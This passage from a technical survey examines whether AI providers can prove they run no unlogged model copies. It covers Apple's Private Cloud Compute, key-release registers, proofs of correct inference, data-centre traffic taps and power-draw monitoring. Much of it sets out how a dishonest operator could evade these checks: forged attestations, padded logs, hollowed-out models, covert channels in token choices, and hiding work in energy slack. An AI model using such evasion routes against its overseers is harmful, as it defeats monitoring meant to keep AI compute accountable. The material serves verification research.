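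This log lists approved software, not individual requests. Nodes that run the same release share the same log entries, so the log doesn't show whether there are a thousand of them or two thousand. Apple also designed PCC so that nobody could reconstruct an inference log afterwards. A node deletes the user's data after answering, and it has no general-purpose logging, only a fixed set of reviewed measurements. This protects privacy, but it leaves auditors without the records they would need to account for a node's work.

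Apple keeps track of individual machines. Before a node enters service, staff photograph its components at high resolution, seal the server and activate a tamper switch. They inspect it again at the data centre, with an outside observer present, and then issue a certificate for keys tied to that node's security chip. In a report published by Apple (2026), Ernst & Young examined the company's statement about its controls over this process for the year to April 2026.

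An auditor could use such certificates to count the nodes that may receive users' data, but the certificates don't limit the number of machines that never receive any. If Apple ran the same model on an uncertified server for its own research, users' devices would send it no data, and every PCC check would still pass.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with the TDX form of TEE, and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the requirements stay the same, including the rule against keeping users' data. Apple still approves all the software. Two of the changes concern the hardware:

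- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet.
- For parts that could leak users' data, the attestation has to rest on security hardware from at least two independent vendors.

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect this layer too. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

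The hardware ledger comes closer than the software log to setting a limit on copies, because it lists machines. If auditors could read it and confirm how many instances each machine can hold, they could calculate the maximum number of copies on the PCC fleet at Google, but not on Google's other machines, which the ledger doesn't list. Apple introduced the ledger to guard against supply-chain tampering and didn't promise outsiders access to it in the announcement.

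### What other AI companies document

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Google's own products. The service combines TEEs on AMD processors with a hardened version of Google's TPU chips. Google publishes a hash of each application program before it handles traffic. A server that passes attestation receives a secret key, and users' devices communicate only with servers that can prove they hold such a key.

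So Google already makes a key depend on attestation, but Google alone runs the checks, against its own internal list of approved values. An outside firm has reviewed the design, and Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. For now, outsiders have to trust Google's decisions about which servers qualify. Meta also uses TEEs for Private Processing, a system for AI features in WhatsApp.

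Anthropic and OpenAI have published plans and designs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says confidential inference is meant to protect model weights as well as users' data.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed a system that looks for misuse across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI uses keys that the customer controls to encrypt any text it stores. The announcement mentions neither TEEs nor attestation, so it gives customers no way to check which software reads the decrypted text. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI employee Tetali, does include confidential computing and attestation among the technologies to explore.

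In a September 2026 survey, Ansari rates 20 ways to govern inference by how close each one is to being used. Ansari checked four suppliers' documentation as it stood in May 2026.

| Mechanism | Rating | Expected time | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation that inference ran in a TEE | Near-term | 2 to 3 years | Suppliers have the hardware but don't offer the feature through their model APIs |
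| A hardware-backed certificate for each output | Requires R&D | 5 to 10 years | No supplier has a working version |

Ansari found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference, and attributed the delay in TEE attestation to product decisions rather than missing technology. The study's ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

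The rating for TEEs also assumes a fairly cooperative company. Ansari judges none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state-level operator. The anonymous forecast *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services like Apple's by mid-2027. But even if every provider did so, users would learn only about the machines that answer them.

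### Releasing the weights only to registered instances

In the strongest proposal for limiting copies, the provider stores the weights only in encrypted form, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to approved machines.

The basic technique for controlling where a model can be decrypted already exists. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, describes a model owner who keeps the decryption keys in dedicated security hardware and releases them to a TEE only after it passes attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls the encrypted model "inert" until then. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* suggests keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU and giving every GPU its own cryptographic identity.

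These designs aim to stop theft. To limit the number of copies as well, the key service would have to count. Suppose the provider has declared 425 instances, and K is the key that decrypts the weights. A hypothetical version could work like this:

1. An independent organisation runs the key service and holds K.
2. A new instance starts in a TEE without K. It generates a fresh pair of keys in protected memory, which serves as its identity for as long as it runs.
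3. The instance sends an attestation that covers its software, its hardware and its new public key.
4. The service confirms that the software is the approved version, which logs every request, and that the hardware is on the declared list. It also checks that fewer than 425 instances are active.
5. It adds the instance to a public register and sends K, encrypted so that only this instance can read it.
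6. The instance decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts work. After every 100,000 requests, it has to ask the service for permission to continue.

The last step is needed because one attestation at startup can't show when an instance stops, and without knowing that, the service could never safely give the instance's place to a new one. A limit on requests also works without a trustworthy clock, which matters because the machine's owner may be able to change the time.

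The approved software must never save K to disk, even in sealed form. If it did, a clone on the same machine could unseal K and start a second instance without a second release of the key. Each instance therefore has to request K again whenever it restarts.

If everything works, the register proves that at most 425 instances can use the encrypted weights at once, and that each runs software that logs its requests. No inference log can prove this. But the limit applies only to the encrypted file, and the provider may have other ways to run the model.

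| What the provider might try | Does key release stop it? |
|---|---|
| Start a 426th instance from the encrypted weights | Yes, the service refuses to send K |
| Remove the logging software from an instance | Yes, the measurement changes and the service refuses |
| Clone an instance on a registered machine | Yes, if no instance ever saves K |
| Run a second copy of the key service | Only if someone outside the provider controls the service and K |
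| Use an unencrypted copy of the weights | No |

If the provider runs the key service, it can approve a 426th instance and leave it out of the register. It can also clone the service, as in the attack on ROTE's startup, so that each clone admits 425 instances. An independent operator would make both attacks harder, and several organisations could each hold part of K so that none could release it alone. The provider must never have held K, because nobody could prove that it had deleted its copy.

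### The copy left over from training

Key release can't limit the number of copies if anyone still has the unencrypted weights. During training, engineers regularly save intermediate versions in case a machine fails. Other staff test the finished model before release. By the time the provider encrypts the weights for the key service, they may have been on thousands of chips and many disks.

Encrypting a file creates a new file and leaves the original unchanged. A provider can delete the original, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy. Suppose it keeps an unencrypted copy on a disk and later loads it on ordinary GPUs. This instance needs no key, so it never contacts the service. The register still lists 425 instances, all with valid attestations, and all their requests are in the log. An intermediate version from shortly before the end of training would serve an insider almost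 as well as the final one.

The provider could close this gap for a future model by training it inside TEEs from the start. The protected machines would generate K among themselves, pass it only to the key service, and encrypt every saved version of the model before it left protected memory. An auditor would need attestations from all the machines for the whole training run, and a single unencrypted backup would invalidate the guarantee. Even then, the provider could secretly repeat the training elsewhere, though this would take a great deal of computing. The method does not work for models that companies have already trained on ordinary machines.

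The proposal is much stronger against thieves than against the provider. If an honest provider deletes its unencrypted copies, an employee who steals the weights file gets only encrypted data. As *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out, a thief would then have to break the same protections that keep users' requests private. Key release can therefore support a provider's claim that nobody has stolen its model, but it can't show whether the provider is running a secret instance.

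### When the suspect owns the machine

Everything so far assumes that the hardware is secure. The usual assumption for SGX, as Wilde and colleagues state it, is that an attacker may control all the software on a machine, including its operating system, but can't compromise the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can sometimes compromise its hardware. Such attackers generally attach equipment to the connection between a processor and its memory, then read or alter data as it passes. Some of these attacks can recover the secret keys that the hardware uses to sign attestations.

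With one of those keys, a provider could sign a valid attestation for a TEE that doesn't exist. The signature, measurement and nonce would all pass the key service's checks, and the service would send K to an ordinary program. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen signing key, but only after it learns of the theft.

A cloud customer may reasonably accept this risk, since an attacker would have to get into a guarded data centre and work on a server without anyone noticing. But a provider under suspicion owns the server and employs the guards, so it can take a machine out of service for a month and ruin several others in practice attempts. It needs to succeed only once, because extracting K or the weights once allows it to run any number of copies.

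Apple's design does take physical attacks into account, but its aim is to protect users' data. A load balancer picks a limited set of nodes for each request without knowing who sent it, and the user's device encrypts the request only for those nodes. This makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised node, and breaking into a single node exposes only a small share of users' data. The weights don't get the same protection, because an attacker who breaks into one node, or a small group if the model is spread over several, can get the entire model.

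Apple's photographs, tamper switches and outside observers would be more useful here if the people in charge of them didn't work for the provider. The rule that attestations must rest on two vendors' hardware would also be more useful, because the provider would have to extract secrets from two different designs. Both measures make it harder to forge an attestation for a machine on the list, but neither applies to a machine that the provider keeps off it.

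## Do proofs of correct inference rule out a second copy?

An attestation shows which software a machine loaded, and a log head commits the provider to the entries it wrote. Neither shows that the entries are true. The provider could answer Ana with a cheaper model but log the declared one, or log requests that no model processed.

Invented requests could hide work like that of W, the unlogged instance that serves only insiders. Suppose the provider says that its 425 declared instances each handled 1,000 requests an hour overnight, but ten of them were really working for insiders. Customers sent only 415,000 requests an hour, so the provider invents the other 10,000. Compute accounting, which checks that declared work explains all the computing a set of chips did, would find nothing missing unless someone also checked that the entries were genuine.

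*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confirming that an operator's declarations are accurate from showing that no undeclared work ran. For the first task, an auditor can rerun a logged request, ask the provider for a proof, or test the service from outside.

### Why the same request can give two answers

If an auditor re-ran 300 randomly chosen entries from that night, the sample would have a 99.9% chance of including an invented one. To make an invented entry pass, the provider would have to run the model on it, which would use up the computing time it was trying to hide. The provider also couldn't reliably pass off copies of genuine entries if every request gets a fresh seed that it can't choose. The seed is a number that determines the random part of the model's word choices, so a copied response usually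 won't match a new seed.

Even with the right seed, an honest re-run can give a different response because of rounding. If a machine keeps only three digits, the order in which it adds numbers matters:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101.

A GPU adds up thousands of products for a single number in a model's calculations, and it splits the sum into parts that it works on in parallel. The split depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together, and it can change the last digit of the result. This usually has no effect, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. Ana's response can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the same instance.

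*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that this variation is rarely random. Cankaya ran common inference software on rented NVIDIA GPUs, without the settings that make results repeatable but slow inference down. With the same setup and batch size, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type at two hosting companies. The number of other requests in a batch could change a result, but their content never did. The exceptions came from certain routines for models with compressed weights, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in no fixed order.

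To repeat a calculation exactly, an auditor needs a record of five things, as well as the seed and other settings for choosing words:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format the provider used
3. how the provider split the model across chips
4. the software versions, including any custom code
5. the batch size at each step

The auditor doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test on a text of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it matched all 71 million intermediate values from one attention block. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most leading models.

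Checking by this method takes little computing power. An auditor who re-runs 3,200 entries has a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry if 0.1% of entries are false. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that doing this every day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 including the extra work of imitating the rounding.

### Unlogged requests in a shared batch

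Exact re-running can also expose some unlogged work. Suppose an instance processes 32 requests together, 31 from customers and one from an insider, and logs only the 31. If the provider reports a batch size of 32, the auditor can see that a request is missing. If it reports 31, the rounding in the customers' results may not match the auditor's re-run, because the chip processed 32 requests together.

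This method has gaps. In Cankaya's tests, neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, and batch size had no effect while the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models use software whose results never depend on batch size, which removes the clue. An agreement could require providers to use software whose results depend on batch size, but the insider's request would still leave no trace in customers' results if it ran on another machine.

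### Proofs for auditors who can't have the weights

Re-running a request requires a copy of the weights, which few providers would give to an outsider. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, and later supplies a short proof that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given response. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, but producing it is slow. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a system that takes up to 15 minutes to produce each proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

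Several newer schemes save time by checking only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which the provider puts all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree before it knows which ones the client will check. The client picks one number in the output and checks that it follows from the weights and the numbers that feed into it. The client then does the same for one of those numbers, and keeps working back until it reaches the input. The provider's part takes milliseconds, but the method reveals some information about the model, and its security argument covers only cases where the provider substitutes a model that behaves very differently.

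In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also apply sampling to fine-tuning, in which a provider adjusts a model using a customer's data. Compute accounting has to cover fine-tuning because a provider could invent training runs as easily as requests. Their system, AFTUNE, divides a run into blocks, such as four layers over three training steps. The provider stores the values at the edges of each block and gives the customer their hashes. The customer later chooses some blocks, and a TEE at the provider's site recomputes them and compares the results. For inference, the blocks are groups of layers. The TEE doesn't need to hold the whole model, and the customer never sees the weights.

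### An auditor posing as a customer

*IMMACULATE*, the scheme with undercover auditors, allows for rounding instead of trying to reproduce it. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. As the server generates a response, it records the scores it gives to possible next tokens and sends the user a commitment to them. If the user turns out to be an auditor, the provider must prove how far those scores are from the full-precision model's scores for the same text.

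The distance stays small when rounding is its only source. For Llama 3 70B, the distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the server ran the model honestly. That share rose to 1.7% when the server used 8-bit numbers instead of the promised 16-bit ones, and to 11% when it used the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The next table shows how many dishonest responses the check flagged, with limits set so that it would wrongly flag no more than about one honest response in 100,000. The ranges cover three sets of questions.

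| Declared model | Flagged when run with 8-bit numbers | Flagged when a smaller model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3–9.7% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.3–3.6% | 96–97% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 2.0–5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0–10.3% | Not tested |

Even a 1% detection rate is useful if the auditor sends enough requests. Suppose the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, so each audit has a 0.1% chance of raising a flag. With 3,000 audits a day, the auditor can expect three flags a day. If the auditor tolerates up to three, an honest provider will almost never fail, but the cheating provider will fail on about 35% of days. Its chance of passing every day for a month is about two in a million.

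Recording the scores slows the service by 1% or less, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original response. According to the paper's abstract, the method allows auditing without trusted hardware, but the prototype runs its checks in a TEE on an Intel processor. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for trusted hardware but would require much more computation.

The scheme assumes a provider that cheats to save money or to overcharge, such as by billing for hidden reasoning that the model never did, which resembles padding a log. *IMMACULATE* treats this overbilling as a form of model substitution and doesn't test it separately. Running W, by contrast, costs the provider money and changes no customer's response, so the provider could run it and still pass every audit.

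### FlashProve-Next proves that a trace exists

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a scheme published in November that keeps the weights secret and needs no trusted hardware. It works with the number formats that real services use, while earlier proofs relied on a simplified integer version of the model.

The provider first publishes a short code, model_id, which commits it to the weights, the number formats, any hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens, and the rounding error it allows in each operation. It then serves requests as usual while recording intermediate values. To audit a response after serving it, the provider commits to this record, called a trace, and proves that a random sample of it is correct. The sample comes from three pools: the computation on the prompt, the computation on the response, and the choice of each token.

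Suppose at least half of one pool is wrong. A single random check misses the fault with a probability of at most ½, and 105 checks all miss it with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider works out which parts to check by hashing its own data, so it could keep changing the data until it got a lucky selection. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts:

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

With other possible errors included, 3 × 105 = 315 checks limit the risk to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If an outsider chooses the sample after the provider has committed to the trace, 153 checks limit the risk to about one in a million.

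These figures apply only if at least half of a pool is wrong, so Song offers no guarantee against a provider that skips slightly less than half of the work. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 checks, and the proof would need about 6.6 times as much computation.

In a test with 153 checks on a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, generating a response took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long. Proving even 1% of responses would therefore roughly double the provider's computing. In a separate test with only 12 checks per proof, the verifier accepted an honest response and rejected all 13 attacks, which included compressed weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports a proof for a model with 70 billion parameters, but according to Song, the proof covered only five of 163 blocks. Lim and Yong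 don't claim that a proof with such low coverage authenticates the whole response.

A valid FlashProve-Next proof shows that the provider holds a trace consistent with model_id. In Song's words, it is "not about which GPU executed what". Suppose W is an exact copy of a declared instance, X. Both match the same model_id, so W could answer Ana and X could produce the proof later. The proof would be valid, and Ana couldn't tell from it that there were two instances.

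The scheme links the turns of a conversation in a hash chain, so a client that keeps the latest hash can detect a rollback or a fork in its own conversation. But Song leaves out any counter of the provider's total requests, because it would reveal how much other customers use the service. A customer with a thousand valid proofs therefore can't tell how many requests the provider handled for anyone else.

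### When a correct response takes less work than declared

Compute accounting also depends on how much computing each request took, which a proof of inference may not show. Gong and colleagues describe a provider that declares a large model but chooses weights that make most of its calculations unnecessary, for example by having some layers pass their input on unchanged. The provider then answers requests by running only the small model inside the large one. Its proofs for the large model are still valid, because the committed weights produce those responses.

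If half of a model's layers do nothing, an auditor who relies on the model's declared size will estimate that each request took about twice as much computing as it did. The provider can then use the difference for W. The attack depends on keeping the weights secret, because an auditor who had them could look for idle layers.

Padding a log can also take less computation than doing the declared work. Some methods check a response against a record of the model's internal values. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write any text and compute matching values afterwards. A model typically reads text three to ten times as fast as it writes it, because it can read many tokens at once but must write them one by one. The provider could therefore create convincing false entries in between a tenth and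 a third of the normal computing time. Checking each token against the seed makes this much harder, since arbitrary text won't match the tokens the model would have generated.

### Tests from outside

Customers can test a service without the provider's help. Many services report log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requests one output token at a time and compares average log probabilities over time. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Other tests compare many full responses with a trusted sample. According to Song, one such test fails if the provider substitutes another model for 20% of requests or fewer.

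An exact duplicate gives these tests nothing to detect. If W has the same weights and settings as X, both give every possible response with the same probability, so for any test,

P(alarm | W answered) = P(alarm | X answered).

The right-hand side is the test's false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses will also flag 1% of W's responses, no matter how many responses the test uses. Rounding differences might distinguish W if it ran on a different type of chip, but the provider's declared instances may also use several types.

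### A complete log as a starting assumption

Rinberg and colleagues designed a scheme to catch a thief who controls an inference server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. A gateway records every prompt, response and seed. A separate server re-runs a random sample and flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose with the recorded seed. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter model, the scheme limited stolen data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

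The scheme depends on an assumption Rinberg and colleagues call "Trusted Logging", that a secure, append-only log records every input, output and seed for messages that pass from the inference server to the gateway. They explain that an attacker who could send responses out without logging them would escape detection. They suggest protecting the records with a Merkle tree and having other systems keep its hashes, but that wouldn't reveal a response missing from the log.

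Assuming complete logging is reasonable in that setting, because the provider is honest and the thief controls only the inference server. When the provider is the suspect, it has to prove that its logs are complete.

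## Can measurements of a data centre rule out unlogged work?

W, the hypothetical instance that works only for insiders, leaves no trace in the provider's log, but it occupies chips and memory and uses electricity, all of which an auditor might measure. The auditor can try to show that the provider's known chips had no capacity left to run an extra copy of the model, instead of trying to prove that no such copy exists.

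*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this kind of compute accounting for a developer that wants to prove it hasn't trained a model above a certain size. The developer produces a receipt for every job its data centres ran. It then shows that none of the jobs belonged to such a training run, and that together they add up to the data centres' full capacity. For an inference log, the sum would be

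unexplained capacity = total capacity − logged work − idle time.

If the unexplained capacity is less than W would need, W can't have run on those chips, but it might have run on others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes undeclared work on declared clusters (groups of connected chips) from undeclared clusters. Measurements inside a data centre can help detect undeclared work on known chips, but finding undeclared clusters requires a search outside it.

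Their report is about agreements between states, and it considers uses of thousands of chips over several months. W might need only eight chips.

### Adding up a cluster's work

An auditor can't easily tell how much computing a chip has done. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may run at anything from below 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to do the accounting:

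| Method | How the auditor measures the total | How much of it the declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient work | Hours in which chips were active | The hours the work would take at the best achievable speed |
| Estimate operations | Operations inferred from readings such as power | The operations the work requires |
| Match physical patterns | Hours in which chips were active | The hours in which power or data traffic looked as the work should |

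The first method is simple but sensitive to the assumed speed. Suppose 100,000 chips are active for an hour, and the auditor believes that this model can reach at most 40% of the chips' theoretical speed. The logged work would take 40,000 chip-hours at full speed, so at 40% it accounts for all 100,000. If the provider's engineers have secretly reached 44%, however, the work took only about 90,900 chip-hours, which leaves about 9,100, enough to run 1,136 eight-chip instances for the hour.

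An honest provider can fail the same test. If its software reaches only 36%, its log accounts for 90,000 chip-hours, and the provider appears to be hiding 1,250 instances. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such providers reach the assumed speed, and watching for physical signs that a provider has exceeded that speed.

Training adds another complication because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Inference doesn't normally involve this repetition, so its operations are easier to count.

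### A tap on every cable

Compute accounting needs a record of declared work that the provider can't rewrite. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that intercepts everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would work like this:

1. A customer's encrypted request reaches a gateway inside the data centre, which decrypts it.
2. The device intercepts the request on its way to the chips. It overwrites parts of the data packets that could carry hidden messages and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
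3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the auditor only the hashes. Responses pass through the device in the same way.
4. The provider keeps the contents, along with a record of which requests and responses belong to each hash.
5. The auditor later picks hashes at random. For each one, the provider sends the contents to a secure facility, which re-runs the requests and checks that the results match the hash.

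The groups of packets can't be too small, because one specialised chip could recover a passage of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month. Storage is less of a problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a provider with 100,000 chips would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, which is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More compact data formats would greatly reduce the storage needed.

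Packets can carry hidden messages in details that normally don't matter. For example, the sender can largely choose each connection's port number. A sender who picks either 5000 or 5001 transmits one bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device replaces the port numbers with random ones.

If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. If the provider's number is 0110 and the auditor's is 1100, the result is 1010, with a 1 wherever the two numbers differ. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

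Either side might also distrust the chips inside the device. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found that no single technique can rule out sabotage by a highly capable attacker during a chip's design or manufacture. Their design therefore doesn't require both sides to trust any one chip. The auditor supplies the chip that computes the hashes, and a passive glass splitter sends the provider a copy of that chip's output. The provider recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving the building.

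The auditor's chip could still send signals by varying when it transmits, so the provider passes the hashes through its own device, which evens out their timing. Another splitter lets the auditor check that this device hasn't changed the hashes. Each side has to trust only its own electronics and some simple optical parts that both can inspect. The design has not been built yet.

### What 3,200 challenges establish

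The sampling formula for undercover tests applies here too. If 0.1% of the hashed records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. But 0.1% can be a lot of traffic. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, 100,000 chips produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 billion.

The formula covers only traffic that the device recorded. If an engineer inside the building gives W a task and stores the result on a machine there, nothing crosses the tapped cables, so the auditor has no hash to challenge. W can run all night this way even if all the recorded traffic is genuine.

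Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the device prevents the export of hidden work's results but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. They argue that enough successful challenges would still be indirect evidence against hidden work, because a cluster that did all the verified work would have had no time for more. That argument depends on knowing how much work the cluster could have done, which is the same problem as with the 40% and 44% figures.

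Some results of unlogged work could also leave the data centre. When a facility re-runs a response, it has to tolerate small rounding differences, so a provider can hide about 0.1 bits per token in its choices between almost equally likely words. In a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. An ordinary token takes about 17 bits, so the same channel could carry more than 2,000 answers a second, each 1,000 tokens long. Exact re-running, described in the previous section, would close most of this channel.

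Insiders would find it even easier to send W its tasks, because customers' prompts are free text and the design does not limit what someone might hide in them.

### Taps, memory tests and guards

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a wider system. It is meant for an agreement between rival states and has to work with chips already in use.

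The draft places taps around groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, so that the taps also record traffic between groups. W would then have to get its tasks and return its results either within one group or through a tap. Taps on the connections between chips within a group are optional. Those connections carry so much data from a model's intermediate calculations that recording it would be difficult and expensive.

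Memory tests, another optional part, fill a machine's memory and disks with random data, like the storage test described earlier, but also set a tight deadline for returning it. A dishonest provider might keep a model in one machine's memory and fetch the auditor's data from a neighbouring machine, but that would take one to two microseconds, compared with 0.2 microseconds or less from the machine's own memory. Cankaya expects this difference to be measurable but knows of no demonstration. Filling a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours, during which the machines couldn't serve customers.

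Wiping the memory in this way removes any hidden model, and a new one would have to come in through a tap. This hinders an undeclared model more than it hinders W, which has the same weights as the declared instances. After the test, the provider has a legitimate reason to reload those weights and can then copy them to other chips in the same group without passing a tap. An auditor could make this harder by leaving the random data on chips that the provider declares idle and continuing to ask for pieces of it.

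Cankaya's draft contains little yet on accounting itself. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory and computing the declared work should use, then comparing that with the tokens the machines actually produced, but leaves the details until other researchers publish theirs.

All of this fails if data can get around the taps. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, of everyone who enters and the devices they touch, and of any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the machines. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen optical parts. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep hidden signals through the air or along power lines below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That would prevent the theft of a large model, but one kilobit a second is still enough to carry about five million tokens of text a day.

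### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter on a machine's power supply gives the auditor a reading that doesn't pass through the provider's chips or software. Every operation uses energy, so in principle the total energy used limits how much work the machine could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight this limit is when the provider is trying to cheat.

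Energy use is a poor measure of how much work a chip has done because the energy per operation varies greatly. On an NVIDIA A100 chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a range from 0.79 picojoules for an 8-bit operation on zeros to 19.5 for a 32-bit operation on more demanding data. Even if the auditor can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the range is still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because of the data. Since the auditor has to allow for data that takes more energy to process, a provider can run its declared work on data that takes less and use the difference to power hidden work.

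Let h be the declared work as a share of what the chip could do, and let β be the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude, on the same scale. For the A100, the energy limit is

β ≤ h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26.

The 0.51 is the energy cost of the cheapest hidden operation, and the 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the power the chip uses for anything other than computing. More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect but leaves less time for it. The worst case is h = 0.42, where β = 1.16. Hidden work can exceed the chip's nominal capacity because that capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work uses 8-bit operations, which run twice as fast. The remaining 58% of the time is therefore enough for 1.16 times the nominal capacity.

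That figure is an upper limit, and no real schedule may reach it. In an actual attack on a chip of the same type, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity while using the same total energy as an honest run. The true worst case for this chip is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, unless the auditor knows more:

| What the auditor can confirm or assume, in addition to the row above | Upper limit on hidden work |
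|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it under known operating conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tested AI workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, with its data in memory | 0.059 |

The assumption about AI workloads is fairly reasonable for W, which runs a language model, although both tests used a single layer of one small model. The chip's clock speed is a greater obstacle. It affects how much energy an operation takes, and no deployable method can yet determine it from outside. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the work barely helps, and the limit stays at about 1.

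### Recognising work by its current

A meter can also show how a chip's power use changes from moment to moment, which reveals something about the type of work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around a power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Inference (reading prompts and generating responses) and idling were permitted, and training was forbidden.

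Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. The resulting monitor raised an alarm when at least three of five successive windows of a recording looked unlike the permitted work. On a test day, the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training, in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

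These results are strong, but they come from one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters. The monitor's accuracy also depends on the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor completely missed the best-disguised training run, and its behaviour on declared work did not reveal the problem. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known examples of forbidden work.

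Other studies have trained software on labelled examples of training and inference. The figures for Rahman and Tajdari and for Gargiulo and Kulp are as Kimpson reports them.

| Study | What it measures | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chips' own sensors, on nine GPU types | 98% accuracy | 43% detection of one form of disguised fine-tuning |
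| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | 97% accuracy on unfamiliar types of model | 48–88% detection of a similar disguise, though a further test raised this to at least 98% |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | Didn't test that disguise |
| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | Power use of a whole data centre | Detected training hidden among inference | Simulated data |

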